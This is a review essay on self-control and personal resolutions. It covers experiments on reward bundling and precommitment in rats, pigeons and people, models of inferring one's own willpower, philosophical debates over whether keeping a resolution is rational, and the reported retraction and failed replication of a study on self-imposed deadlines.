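Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, found a bundling effect in eight rats. One lever gave a rat sugar water immediately, and another gave it 150 microlitres after three seconds. They varied the immediate amount from 25 to 150 microlitres over 72 sessions. In half the sessions, one press delivered the chosen reward three times, six seconds apart. When the immediate amount was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres, the rats chose the delayed reward more often if it came in threes. The difference was statistically significant in both halves of the experiment. Rats presumably don't think about setting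 precedents, so adding up a series of rewards doesn't require a rule. But each press committed the rat to all three rewards, whereas people find it difficult to keep to a choice when they can change their minds before each reward.

Kirby and Guastello's students had all preferred the smaller sum as a single choice, so just knowing that the choice would be repeated seems to have made a third of the first group more patient. Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, found the opposite when they compared people who knew about a later choice with people who didn't. When students were offered a large cookie or a plain fat-free yoghurt as a single choice, 47.5% took the cookie, but 70% did when they knew they would have the same choice a week later. The pattern was similar for films, magazines and money. Among MBA students choosing between 100 rupees now and 175 in two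 weeks, the share taking the 100 rose from 37% to 65% when they knew they would face the choice again a month later. Nearly all of that rise came from people who scored high on self-control.

Khan and Dhar attribute this to optimism, because people who expect to be good next week feel less guilty about taking the cookie now. In one of their experiments, 67% of women predicted that they would pick a serious magazine the following week, but only 36% of a comparable group did. When the students heard that their choice today was the best indicator of what they would choose next week, the share taking the cookie fell from 90% to 53%. That supports Ainslie's claim that believing in a link matters. But 47% of students took the cookie when the choice stood alone, so believing in the link only offset the effect of knowing about next week's choice. There was no sign that it made students more restrained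 than they were with a single choice.

### Inferring one's own willpower

Bénabou and Tirole assume that the smoker is unsure how strong her will is, because otherwise she would learn nothing about it from another lapse. They also assume that she can remember what she did but not how past cravings felt, so she has to judge her willpower from her record, as an outsider would.

Suppose a smoker decides on Saturday morning whether to try to go without cigarettes for the day. Smoking from the start is worth 6 to her. If she tries but gives in that afternoon, she gets 7, because a few hours without smoking are better than none. If she holds out all day, she gets 13, minus 4 for the cravings. On Sunday she faces the same choice.

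In the morning, smoking is immediate and the benefits of trying are not, so smoking's value of 6 feels like 8. In the afternoon, the cravings are immediate. Their cost of 4 feels like 5.3 if she is strong-willed and 6.7 if she is weak-willed, and she learns which she is when the cravings come. Holding out gains her 13 − 7 = 6, which is more than 5.3 but less than 6.7. If only Saturday mattered, she would hold out if strong-willed and give in if weak-willed.

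On Sunday morning, trying is worth 9 if she is strong-willed and 7 if she is weak-willed, while smoking feels worth 8. She tries only if she thinks she is at least as likely to be strong-willed as not. Suppose she is weak-willed but begins the weekend with that belief. If she gives in on Saturday afternoon and remembers it, she won't try on Sunday and will get 6 instead of 7. She therefore loses 7 by giving in on Saturday, rather than 6. This is more than 6.7, so she holds out. On Sunday afternoon she gives in, because doing so can't affect a later choice.

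Holding out is harder if she thinks at first that she has only a one in four chance of being strong-willed. If she were certain to hold out on Saturday whether she was strong-willed or weak-willed, she would learn nothing from a day without smoking, and she still wouldn't try on Sunday. In equilibrium, she holds out on Saturday one time in three if she is weak-willed, which is rare enough that a successful Saturday raises her confidence that she is strong-willed to one half.

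Outside restrictions can interfere with this learning. If a friend had locked up her cigarettes on Saturday, she would have learned nothing about her willpower from her success. Bénabou and Tirole conclude that early restrictions help people with very little confidence, harm those with a moderate amount and make no difference to those with plenty.

### Exceptions and excessive strictness

Suppose that on a rare bad Saturday, the strain of holding out is 6.5 instead of 4. The gain from holding out is still 6, so even on a calm view she ought to smoke. If she is strong-willed, the strain feels like 8.7, which also exceeds the gain. But if she will take any lapse as proof of weakness, giving in on Saturday will stop her trying on Sunday, and her payoff that day will fall from 9 to 6. Giving in would then lose her 9 in total, 6 on Saturday and 3 on Sunday. Because this is more than 8.7, she holds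 out when she shouldn't.

Bénabou and Tirole describe four rules that can emerge, depending on the costs and on how confident she is.

| Rule | Strong-willed, ordinary day | Strong-willed, bad day | Weak-willed, ordinary day | Weak-willed, bad day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive | holds out | gives in | gives in | gives in |
| Flexible | holds out | gives in | holds out | gives in |
| Bright line | holds out | holds out | holds out | gives in |
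| Compulsive | holds out | holds out | gives in | gives in |

The flexible rule is often the best, but it works only if the smoker can tell afterwards whether Saturday was a bad day. If she can't, a weak-willed smoker can give in on an ordinary day and remember it as a bad one. On Sunday she therefore has to distrust the excuse, and the flexible rule stops working. In the model, easy excuses make weak-willed people more lax and strong-willed people stricter, since a strong-willed person who gives in for a good reason can no longer prove to herself that she had one.

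The strictness of a bright line at least helps weak-willed people resist temptation on ordinary days. A compulsive rule lacks that benefit, because the weak-willed give in anyway and the strong-willed suffer on bad days to show that they are different. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that misers, workaholics and people with anorexia may be following compulsive rules. In the model, such people fear that they care too little about the future, although they appear to care too much. Bénabou and Tirole offer no patient data to support this interpretation.

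Kivetz and Simonson ran an experiment on people who seem to find their own rules too strict. About a quarter of the participants chose a luxury, such as a massage or a gourmet meal, over a cash prize of equal or higher value, explaining that they would have spent the cash on things like rent. People who trusted themselves to spend money on pleasure would have taken the cash, but the experiment doesn't show that those who chose the luxury were afraid of looking weak to themselves.

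### When a rule holds

A person keeps a rule when a lapse would gain them less now than it puts at risk. The amount at risk depends on how much the later choices are worth, how much a lapse would lower the chance of restraint in them, and how likely the person is to notice the lapse, remember it and count it as a lapse.

A rule holds only if enough later choices depend on it. The woman who is offered 5 or 10 can't keep to a rule that covers only two choices, and the smoker gives in on Sunday because no days of the weekend remain after it. We should expect rules to weaken towards the end of any fixed period, such as a month without alcohol.

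Forgetting lapses has the same effect as shortening the series. With ten later choices at stake, a lapse had to lower the chance of later restraint by 35 percentage points. If she forgets half her lapses, the ones she remembers have to lower it by 70. The weak-willed smoker who starts out confident must expect at least a two-in-three chance of remembering a lapse. Keeping a diary can help, even if she would rather not write down her lapses. In Bénabou and Tirole's model she records her successes and can infer a lapse from a blank page, provided that inventing a convincing success is too much trouble. Ainslie has reported that behaviour therapists regularly see patients act impulsively less often when they record their impulsive acts.

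She also has to recognise a lapse, which is easier if the rule draws a clear line. An alcoholic might tell herself that a drink on New Year's Eve won't affect the rest of the year, but she could say the same of her birthday, a friend's birthday or Saturdays. "No drinks" is an obvious place to draw the line, whereas a dieter has to eat something and can always move the line a little further. Ainslie thinks this is why most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, but only 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off. Dieting may also be harder for other reasons, such as hunger. The figures come from studies published between 1975 and 2002.

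A clear rule can also make restraint take less effort. Ainslie cites Orthodox Jewish smokers who smoke during the week but never on the Sabbath, and who report that abstaining that day takes little effort. This is hard to explain with models in which the effort of resisting depends only on the strength of the temptation. But the Sabbath rule is not purely personal, because family and neighbours would notice someone smoking.

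### Whether today's choice affects later ones

A sceptic might say that the smoker is confusing a sign with a cause. Either she will smoke next week or she won't, and smoking tonight would only reveal which, so refusing tonight's cigarette would not help her abstain next week.

Ainslie replies with a thought experiment he credits to Monterosso. An angel tells a smoker trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does tonight. She then has no reason to refuse tonight's cigarette. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after tonight, she has no reason to refuse it either, because one cigarette is harmless. Tonight's choice matters only while her later smoking is in doubt. Ainslie infers that it matters as a precedent, since it has no physical effect on her later choices.

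The story doesn't quite establish that, because by fixing the future, the angel rules out every way tonight's cigarette could affect it, including physical ones such as a renewed craving. People also behave only partly as the story suggests. Khan and Dhar told some students which snack they would get the following week. When it was yoghurt, 90% took the cookie now, much as the smoker would if she were sure of never smoking again. When it was another cookie, only 42.5% did, about the same as when the choice stood alone. This is weak evidence against him, since a second cookie matters much less than a lifetime of smoking.

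Bénabou and Tirole's model is a better reply to the sceptic. In it, the smoker decides on Sunday morning whether to try to abstain by looking at what she did on Saturday. Saturday's cigarette therefore helps cause Sunday's by changing what she believes about herself. The sceptic is right only about people whose later choices don't depend on such beliefs.

People also seem to act for the sake of a good sign even when the act plainly cannot cause what it signals. In an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky, some participants heard that tolerating very cold water was a sign of a healthy heart, and others heard that it was a sign of an unhealthy one. The first group then kept their hands in the water for longer and the second group for less time, though this could not change the health of their hearts. The experiment does not show whether it is rational to keep a rule for such reasons.

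Gold adapts a theory of how members of a team cooperate. The smoker asks what all her selves should do between now and next year, rather than what she should do now, and then does her part, without having to treat tonight's choice as a sign of anything. Gold models this as a game in which the benefit comes only if enough of the selves contribute, as it might if a few cigarettes a year did no harm but a few hundred did. In this account, willpower is the ability to identify with the person who exists over the whole period, so the self who wants a cigarette outside the bar must still think of herself as that person.

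## Philosophical arguments on whether keeping a resolution is rational

A smoker who refuses a cigarette outside the bar has kept her resolution, but she may not have acted rationally. Suppose she has undergone a judgement shift and now thinks that one cigarette would be best. If she refuses it, she acts against her own judgement (akrasia), which most philosophers regard as irrational. If she smokes it, she does what she thinks best but regrets it the next morning. Ainslie's personal rules avoid this difficulty by changing what she prefers, because a smoker who believes that tonight's cigarette puts her whole series of refusals at risk would rather refuse it. The difficulty remains for a smoker who has considered that risk and still wants the cigarette.

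### Three ways to spend a coffee break

Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, illustrates the puzzle with a woman on a coffee break. At the start of the break, she would most like to watch one episode of a series and then go back to work. Her second choice is to watch nothing, which would leave her bored but let her finish her work. Her last choice is to watch two episodes, because then she wouldn't finish it. After the first episode, she would most like to watch another, and she still prefers having watched one to having watched none. After the break, she returns to her original ranking.

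The philosopher Edward McClennen distinguished three ways of making such a series of choices. A myopic chooser acts on her current ranking without asking whether it will last, so she starts watching, intending to stop, and then watches the second episode. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she wouldn't stop after one episode, so she sees her options as two episodes or none, and she chooses none. A resolute chooser picks the plan she likes best at the outset and carries it out.

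| Chooser | Episodes watched | Rank before the break | Rank when tempted | Rank afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 2 | worst | best | worst |
| Sophisticated | 0 | second | worst | second |
| Resolute | 1 | best | second | best |

McClennen argued that it is rational to be resolute in a case like this because the resolute chooser does better than the sophisticated one by every ranking she ever has. The sophisticated chooser precommits by giving up the first episode to keep herself from the second. Other forms of precommitment require less sacrifice. *Guard against temptation* (Gold, 2021) describes the same problem with a packet of biscuits, where the eater can bet a colleague that she will stop at one, or give the rest of the packet away. But she still has to find a colleague or lose the biscuits, and a resolute chooser doesn't have to do either.

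Some resolutions fail McClennen's test. Suppose stopping on a cliffhanger would annoy the woman so much that, after one episode, she would rather have watched nothing. Keeping the resolution would then leave her worse off, by the ranking she has when tempted, than if she had been sophisticated and watched nothing. She should not make that resolution, or should drop it if she has.

Some theorists deny that anyone can be resolute in this sense. Verbeek (2007) reports in *Rational Self-Commitment* that Elster held that a person prefers one thing to another if and only if he chooses it when offered both, so nobody ever chooses against his preferences. Verbeek's example is a modern Ulysses, an office worker who wants to go home to dinner but expects to change his mind when his friends call to him from a bar named the Sirens. On Elster's view, he has to take another route home. Verbeek rejects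 the definition and treats preferences as judgements about which option is better, and he holds that people can act against such judgements.

The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro suggested instead that a genuine decision removes the other options, so that once Ulysses has decided to go home, he can't enter the bar. This doesn't explain why he shouldn't enter it, which was the original question. Verbeek objects that Shapiro's view would also make deciding a perfect cure for weakness of will. If Ulysses drank all evening, Shapiro would have to conclude that he had never really decided to go home, and nobody could criticise him for abandoning his decision.

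### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka devised a case in which you would profit from intending to do something but gain nothing by doing it. Someone offers you an enormous sum of money if you form the intention to drink a toxin that will make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a reliable brain scanner detects the intention, you will get the money before it is time to drink, and you can keep it whether or not you drink. Once you have the money, drinking would only make you ill, so it seems rational to change your mind. But you know this in advance, so it seems that you can't form the intention and will never get the money.

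David Gauthier thought that a rational person could form the intention and should then drink. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he proposed judging whole ways of deliberating, rather than single acts, by how well they serve a person's preferences. When the time comes to act on an assurance, she should compare how well she will do by keeping it with how well she would have done had she never given it. Thoma points out that the same comparison works for resolutions. Without a resolution, the woman on her coffee break would have watched nothing, assuming she is otherwise sophisticated. Even when tempted, she prefers one episode to none, so she should stop at one.

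By this test, you should drink the toxin, because you will end up rich and briefly ill, which is better than if you had never formed the intention to drink it. If the toxin turned out to be lethal, you should not drink it, because you would have been better off without the plan.

Michael Bratman disagreed with Gauthier about whether it is rational to drink the toxin. He thought it must be rational to drop an intention when carrying it out would bring only harm, even if having the intention was profitable. At most, it might be rational to make yourself irrational for the afternoon. Bratman's agent stays well but gets no money, because the scanner finds no intention to drink. Gauthier's agent does better by becoming rich after a day's illness, but Bratman denies that this makes it rational to drink.

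Bratman thinks that plans should affect what people do. In Verbeek's account of his planning theory, people make plans because they have too little time and information to work everything out when they act. Someone who plans to attend a conference has settled that she is going. She can choose a train later, and she no longer considers going to a faculty meeting on the same day. The plan is useful only if she doesn't keep reconsidering it, though new information can be a good reason to reconsider.

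Verbeek uses this theory to defend Ulysses, who decides in advance because he distrusts the judgement he will have outside the bar. He contrasts Ulysses with Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls repulsive but has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark also expects his preferences to change, but what is good for him will really have changed by the time he is 16, so he has no reason to distrust the preferences he will have then and shouldn't resolve to avoid girls for life.

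In later work, which Gold describes, Bratman says more about someone who has already started to reconsider her resolution. He supposes that she aims to govern her own life over time. When she is tempted, she can foresee that she will regret giving in, and this can bring her overall outlook back into line with the resolution. Regret also distinguishes temptation from the toxin case, because the woman who watches a second episode has unfinished work to regret, while someone who doesn't drink the toxin wakes up the next day rich and well. Bratman thinks there are good reasons to aim to govern one's own life, but not that rationality requires it, so his argument may not apply to someone who lacks that aim.

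### Refusing to reopen the question

Holton argues in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* that Gauthier and Bratman are each partly right, because whether to reconsider an intention is a separate question from whether to revise it after reconsidering. Reconsidering an intention means suspending it and weighing the options again. A person can have good reason not to reconsider even if reconsidering would give her good reason to revise.

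In his later book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton describes a resolution as an intention to do something together with "a further intention not to let that intention be deflected" (quoted in Liberman 2016, *Reconsidering Resolutions*). A smoker who resolves to quit intends to have no more cigarettes and also intends not to reconsider that decision. If she doesn't reconsider it outside the bar, her judgement has no opportunity to shift.

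A person who has got up at six to run every day for months may do it automatically, but someone who has just quit smoking has to watch for her own hand reaching for the packet. Holton thinks she needs something between reconsidering the resolution and not thinking about it at all, which he calls rehearsal. She reminds herself of the resolution, and perhaps of her reasons for it, without suspending it. He compares a resolution to the bolts on a sluice gate. It is safe to inspect them, but someone who takes them out to feel the force of the water won't be able to hold it back. Rehearsal can easily turn into reconsideration, however, especially if she dwells on how pleasant a cigarette would be.

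It may seem impossible to control one's thoughts in this way. If someone tells you not to think of the number two, you will think of it. But if he tells you not to work out a long multiplication, you can easily obey, because it takes several steps and you can decline to take them. Holton suggests that talking oneself out of a resolution also takes several steps. The smoker can't prevent the thought of a cigarette, but she may be able to avoid going through the case for having one. He calls the effort this takes willpower, and admits that he knows of no studies that test this suggestion. (Whether willpower runs down with use is a question for experiments.)

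Holton defends this habit on the practical ground that people who have it do better at achieving their long-term goals. But the habit seems to let people create reasons just by making up their minds, which philosophers call bootstrapping. He imagines a young, healthy smoker who ought to give up soon, though no particular day matters. She has no reason to refuse this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop next week, but she seems to have one if she has resolved to stop today, even though the cigarette is the same in both cases.

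Holton replies that a smoker's resolution to quit gives her a reason not to reconsider, rather than a reason not to smoke. This reason applies when the urge to reconsider comes from the desires she made the resolution to withstand, and only very unusual circumstances override it. If she reconsiders anyway, the resolution is just one consideration among many and may not outweigh the others. To show that a habit of not reconsidering needn't be irrational, Holton imagines a perverse god who punishes people for every correct long division. They could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would be irrational, or they could avoid long division, which is like refusing to reconsider.

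Holton agrees with Bratman that anyone who reconsiders in the toxin case should decide not to drink. He is less sure whether you should reconsider. You have the money, so the intention no longer serves any purpose, but the wish to avoid a day's illness is what it was supposed to withstand. A habit of never reconsidering has to be useful in general, and such offers are too rare for that. If people could get food only by intending to suffer pointlessly afterwards, parents would bring up their children not to reconsider such intentions, and he thinks this would be rational. Similarly, he thinks someone whose neighbour has already done his half of a bargain should do hers without asking herself whether to.

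Some resolutions should still be dropped. Holton's example is a man who resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one. His reason was trivial and his thirst is justified, so persisting would be stubborn. A person can also drop a resolution without weakness if she becomes convinced that it rested on a mistake, unless temptation produced the conviction. It isn't clear how people can recognise these exceptions. Holton says the habit of not reconsidering has to be unreflective, because anyone deciding whether to reconsider is already reconsidering. The thirsty man therefore has to notice that his thirst is a good reason to stop, without first weighing it against his resolution.

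Gold raises two further problems. If the biscuit-eater reconsiders, she has no other way to resist on Holton's account, and it is then rational for her to eat the second biscuit. Even if she doesn't reconsider, she can infer from remembering her resolution that her judgement has probably shifted. It is odd to call her rational for keeping to the plan when she can so easily work out that she no longer agrees with it.

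### Whether temptation reaches the intention not to reconsider

If a doughnut is attractive enough to make someone abandon her intention not to eat it, it may also make her abandon her intention not to reconsider. Sarah Paul and John Maier both raised this worry in reviews of Holton's book. Liberman thinks they are right but that the conclusion doesn't follow automatically, since one intention is about eating and the other is about thinking. She connects them with a principle about means and ends. If a person sees a reason to achieve something, and sees only one sensible way of doing it, she will see an equally strong reason to do it that way. For example, if she has a reason to spend a long weekend in New York and lives in Los Angeles, she has an equally strong reason to buy a plane ticket. Liberman then argues in six steps:

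1. Temptation makes it seem to the dieter that there is a reason to eat the doughnut.
2. If she is to make sense of her own behaviour, she has to eat it intentionally, so there seems to be a reason to intend to eat it.
3. She can't consistently intend both to eat it and not to eat it, so there seems to be a reason to give up her intention not to.
4. The sensible way to give up an intention is to reconsider it first, so there seems to be a reason to reconsider.
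5. She intends not to reconsider, and it would be irrational to do so while still intending not to. There therefore seems to be a reason to give up that intention as well.
6. To give it up sensibly, she has to reconsider it too.

The apparent reason is as strong at the end as at the beginning. Holton needs something like the first four steps to explain why people give up ordinary intentions when tempted, and the last two rely on the same kind of reasoning. Adding willpower doesn't help much. If the temptation is 10 units too strong for the willpower protecting a person's intention not to eat the doughnut, it will also be 10 units too strong for the same willpower protecting her intention not to reconsider. A third intention, not to reconsider the second, would have the same weakness.

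Liberman claims only that the extra intention doesn't make such resolutions reliable, not that they always fail. Holton might reply that a dieter with the right habit says "no, thank you" before reaching step two. The reply is reasonable, but it relies on the habit, and the extra intention adds little.

Liberman proposes that a resolution combines an intention to act with a desire not to reconsider it. People often act against their desires without being irrational, as when they file their taxes, so step five fails. Desires also vary in strength, which explains why her resolution to read *Don Quixote* is weaker than her resolution to pursue her research. Holton had objected that wanting to be resolute for its own sake is close to a fetish, and that resisting temptation feels like an effort rather than the victory of a stronger desire. Liberman answers that the dieter can care about carrying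 out this particular plan and may also need to make an effort.

On this view, a person has to care whether she keeps her resolution, and she should drop it when new information shows that it no longer makes sense. Her desire to keep it avoids Liberman's argument if acting against that desire needn't be irrational. But in that case, the desire helps to explain how the dieter resists the doughnut, not why she would be irrational to eat it.

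### Changing preferences and the standard of rationality

Later papers by Gold and Sun try to explain how an agent can rationally keep a resolution even after she has begun to reconsider it. Any such account has to deal with Thoma's argument that the usual defences of resoluteness lack a fixed standard for judging whether it benefits the agent. Gauthier and McClennen both say that resolute people do better by their own standards. In rational choice theory, those standards are normally the preferences people have when they act, and temptation changes those preferences.

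To defend keeping a resolution, Gauthier first asks which way of deliberating best serves a person's preferences, and then calls an act rational if that way of deliberating recommends it. He developed this argument for a case from Hume, in which two farmers, A and B, could help each other with the harvest, and A's field ripens first. Once B has helped him, A would prefer not to help in return. B foresees this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone. If A deliberates in Gauthier's way, B can trust him to return the help, and both do better. Each farmer's ranking of the outcomes never changes, so it provides a fixed standard by which Gauthier's way is better.

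The woman on her coffee break has no such standard. Before the break, her preferences favor a way of deliberating that makes her stop after one episode, but when she is tempted, they favor one that lets her watch both. Thoma argues that evaluating ways of deliberating instead of acts doesn't help, because her changed preferences apply to those too.

In 1997, Gauthier suggested that someone tempted to watch a second episode should be guided by what she wants for similar occasions in the future. Even while tempted today, she prefers to watch only one tomorrow, and she would rather always stop at one than always give in. Thoma replies that she would like it even better to stop at one every day except today. Choosing good means to one's ends doesn't require consistency, though consistency may be admirable. Adding that people who make no exceptions do better in life doesn't help, because she would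 prefer to make just one exception to that policy too.

McClennen treats the woman's successive selves as partners who all gain by cooperating. If the selves are separate agents, the one who has to stop watching never agreed to anything. She is like a farmer who returns from a break to find that his neighbour has harvested the rest of his field unasked, and who has no self-interested reason to return the favour. If the selves are one agent, the woman has changed her mind, and keeping the resolution is like insisting on helping a neighbour who now dislikes you and would rather harvest alone.

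Thoma therefore suggests giving up the assumption that present preferences are the standard. When the woman is tempted, her preferences may misrepresent what she cares about. If what she cares about stays the same and favours one episode, it is rational for her to stop after one, however she manages it, and she doesn't need Gauthier's or McClennen's arguments to justify it. If what she cares about has really changed, their arguments fail as before. Thoma leaves room for a two-level argument in one case, where a person's underlying concerns are compatible with more than one ranking. Sticking to one ranking would at least keep her from watching nothing, which is worse than watching one episode on either ranking.

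If rationality is judged by a person's endorsed preference, the smoker is rational to refuse the cigarette even while she thinks smoking it would be best. But the earlier preference isn't always the better guide. In an example Thoma cites from Chrisoula Andreou, a woman makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her preference during labour may better represent what she truly cares about, and if so she should drop the resolution.

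### Reasoning as a person over time

Gold answers Thoma by distinguishing how successive selves relate to each other from how they relate to the person they make up. She compares the selves to successive governments. A law passed by one government stays in force until a later one repeals it, but every government is meant to serve the whole nation, including citizens not yet born. Similarly, the self who wants a second biscuit doesn't have to obey an earlier self. But if she asks what is best for the person over time, the answer is still one biscuit, because nothing has changed at the level of the person.

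Gold had already proposed that people can reason like members of a team. Her later paper adds a role for intentions. An earlier self works out the best plan and stores it in memory, much as a football coach tells each player what to do, so later selves don't have to repeat the calculation. The plan is worth making even if the earlier self isn't sure that later selves will follow it, because it will be ready for any who think of themselves as the whole person. Remembering the plan may also prompt them to think that way. This can help even after the biscuit-eater has started to reconsider, because when she reasons as the whole person, she concludes that she should stop.

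It is hard to explain why someone ought to reason as a whole person rather than as her momentary self. Gold accepts that it is rational for the momentary self to eat the second biscuit and for the whole person to stop. Instrumental rationality starts from an agent's ends, so it can't settle which agent to be. It isn't enough to say that stopping has better results for all her selves together. If that is why she should count her future selves equally, it is hard to see why she shouldn't count everybody else equally too.

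Gold suggests looking outside instrumental rationality for a reason to keep a resolution. People have projects, such as staying healthy, that make sense only for someone who persists over time, and they may also have Bratman's aim of governing themselves. Her reply therefore shows how resisting temptation can be rational, but not that someone who identifies only with her present self is making a mistake. On Gold's account, people should give up a resolution when it is no longer best for the whole person. She warns that they can deceive themselves about this, because a tempted self may mistake a passing view for a lasting change of mind.

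### Resolutions as reasons

Sun begins *The Normative Power of Resolutions* with a gambler from Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* who resolves to quit, but walks up to the table the next day and finds that his resolution doesn't stop him from gambling. Bratman can point out that people who never keep their plans achieve very little. Sun thinks this doesn't explain what is wrong with giving in on that evening, because one evening's gambling won't ruin a person's ability to plan. She argues that by resolving not to gamble, he gave himself an additional reason not to, and that if he changes his mind, he overlooks this reason or gives it too little weight.

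Sun compares resolutions to promises. If I promise to collect you from the airport, you can plan your day assuming I will be there. Similarly, a writer who resolves to watch only one episode this evening can plan tomorrow assuming she will have written something tonight. Some philosophers think promises bind us because they create such expectations, and others think they bind us because they give the other person authority over what we do. Sun argues that both explanations work for resolutions too. They also fit the way people talk. A friend doing yoga at six in the morning, too tired and grumpy to remember why it is good for her, may say she is doing it because she told herself she would.

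Sun accepts that keeping a resolution can mean acting against one's present judgement, but denies that this is always less rational than following it. If a person with anorexia eats a piece of cake despite judging that she shouldn't, she may be responding to her reasons better than she did in making that judgement.

The main objection is the bootstrapping problem that Holton tried to avoid. John Broome, whom Sun quotes, asks, "How could you create a reason for yourself out of nothing?" If deciding created a reason, then deciding on an act you had no reason for or against would make it what you ought to do. Broome finds this implausible. Ruth Chang thinks that people can create reasons by an act of will, but only when their other reasons don't settle the matter.

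Sun replies that promises also create reasons, and nobody objects that this is bootstrapping. Her comparison also shows when a resolution should be dropped. If the flight is cancelled, my promise to meet you no longer binds me. Similarly, a donkey that has resolved to walk to the bale of hay on its right should turn round if the wind blows the bale away. A stronger reason can also outweigh a resolution, as when a friend who has just had a break-up wants company in front of the television. Philosophers disagree about whether a promise to do something immoral creates any reason at all, and Sun thinks her view is compatible with either answer. If the writer resolves to watch television when she knows she should be working, she gains a reason to watch it, but one too weak to make watching rational.

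The comparison between resolutions and promises is weakest when temptation is strong. If I promise you a lift, only you can release me, but I can apparently release myself from a promise to myself, and I will be glad to when I am tempted. Liberman notes that some philosophers doubt for this reason that anyone can make a binding promise to herself. Sun says that good resolutions have authority because they represent where a person really stands. But then perhaps her stance itself makes giving in irrational, and the resolution does little more than remind her of it.

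### Whether a resolute agent needs precommitment

If any of these defences succeeds, a rational person could sometimes do without precommitment. Andreou concludes that precommitment may be needlessly roundabout for an agent who can be resolute.

Being resolute also leaves an agent freer to change her mind. The woman in labour can drop her resolution and have the epidural, which she couldn't do if she had chosen a hospital that didn't offer them. Andreou, whom Sun cites, points out that even a broken resolution can serve as an anchor. A viewer who fails to stop after one episode may watch for another hour but not for the whole night, because she still remembers roughly where she meant to stop. A one-off fine is less useful here, because once she has incurred it, it gives her no reason to stop before the third episode.

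But these arguments all depend on a person being able to keep her resolution, and none of them shows how many people can. Even if it would be rational for the woman on her coffee break to stop after one episode, she still has to predict whether she will. If she has made and broken the same resolution every afternoon this month, a sleep timer is the more direct way to watch just one.

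## Laboratory experiments on precommitment and effortful resistance

An experimenter can give many subjects the same temptation, let some of them precommit, and compare the results, whereas a woman deciding whether to set a sleep timer can judge only from her own past evenings. Some of the earliest of these experiments used pigeons, which can't guess what the experimenter hopes to find.

### Pigeons that gave up an option

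Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, choice and self-control*, let pigeons choose between two seconds of access to grain immediately and four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The birds always took the immediate reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two options. One led, after T seconds, to the same choice as before, and the other led, after the same delay, to the larger reward only. When T was short, the birds chose the first option and then took the smaller reward, but when T was long, they chose the option that led only to the larger one.

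Ainslie's hyperbola predicts this switch. Suppose a pigeon's impatience, k, is 1 per second. When the smaller reward is available immediately, it is worth 2 and the larger one is worth 4/5 = 0.8. Ten seconds earlier, the smaller is worth 2/11 ≈ 0.18 and the larger 4/15 ≈ 0.27. This bird should start binding itself once T exceeds three seconds.

The pigeon can precommit without understanding temptation. After enough trials, it has learned that leaving the choice open leads to two seconds of grain, so it only has to compare a small meal in T seconds with a large one in T + 4 seconds.

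In a similar experiment published in 1974, Ainslie gave pigeons a small amount of food at once for pecking a key and a larger amount later for leaving it alone. Most of them pecked on more than 95% of trials. He then added a key of another colour, available earlier, and pecking it stopped the first key from appearing. Although this took a single peck, only three of the ten birds came to do it consistently. Those three did not peck the earlier key when it had no effect on the first, so they weren't pecking it just because it was coloured.

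In both experiments, a bird that had committed itself could not reverse its choice. *Commitment using punishment* (1996) describes pigeons that could choose a weaker restriction, which punished them for taking the smaller reward but did not prevent it. Some birds chose this restriction and occasionally took the smaller reward anyway, which left them worse off than if they had never committed, like the partially naive gym-goer.

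### The best-known study of deadlines

For more than twenty years, the best-known experimental evidence on precommitment in people came from *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002). The paper reported that people set themselves deadlines with penalties for lateness, and that these deadlines improved their work, though less than evenly spaced deadlines set by someone else. *Psychological Science* retracted the paper in September 2026, so its results no longer count as evidence.

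The first main study, as published, took place in an executive-education course at MIT, where 99 professionals had to write three short papers. One section had evenly spaced deadlines. Students in the other section chose their own deadlines at the start and lost 1% of a paper's grade for each day it was late. They had good reasons to choose the last day of the course for all three papers, since they would get no feedback before then and no credit for being early, and they could still finish sooner without telling the instructor. Yet only 27% did so. On average, they set their deadlines about 42, 26 and 10 days before the end of the course.

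Students with imposed deadlines reportedly got better grades than students who set their own, by about three points out of 100. This could have been because students take an instructor's deadlines more seriously than their own. To test this, Ariely and Wertenbroch compared the students with imposed deadlines to only those who had chosen to spread their deadlines out, and reported that the difference shrank by 59%. They concluded that the timing of the deadlines mattered more than who had set them.

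In the second study, 60 students proofread three texts of about ten pages, each containing 100 planted mistakes. The texts came from a program that generates grammatical but meaningless postmodern prose. Students earned 10 cents for each mistake they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. A third had a deadline every week, a third chose their own deadlines, and a third had a single deadline after three weeks. The weekly group reportedly found 136 mistakes on average, the single-deadline group found 71, and the group that chose its own deadlines fell in between.

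### The replication

The economists Hyndman and Bisin repeated the proofreading study, and *Psychological Science* published their results in July 2026. In *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2025), they say they asked for the original instructions in 2014. Wertenbroch replied that Ariely had run the studies, and Ariely replied that he no longer had the instructions. Hyndman and Bisin therefore worked from the published description and used the same text generator. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods.

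According to their April 2025 draft, they recruited 124 participants and randomly assigned them to the same three conditions. They moved the proofreading online and took steps to make it hard to paste the text into a spelling checker. They doubled the payment to 20 cents and the penalty to $2. They also paid each participant $10 for taking part, $5 of which could go towards late penalties.

Deadlines made almost no difference to the number of mistakes found, the days of delay or the money earned. In this experiment, the F statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, had to be above about 3 for a difference to be statistically significant. It was 0.18 for mistakes, 0.35 for delay and 0.22 for earnings, and it was also well below 3 for all three measures among the roughly fifty people who submitted every task.

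Many participants also gave up, whereas Ariely and Wertenbroch had mentioned no dropouts. Even the weekly group, which submitted the most, turned in only 52% of its tasks. It is hard to call this a failure of self-control, because the texts were nonsense and a perfect score on one earned $20. Someone who stopped after two pages may have correctly concluded that the job wasn't worth doing.

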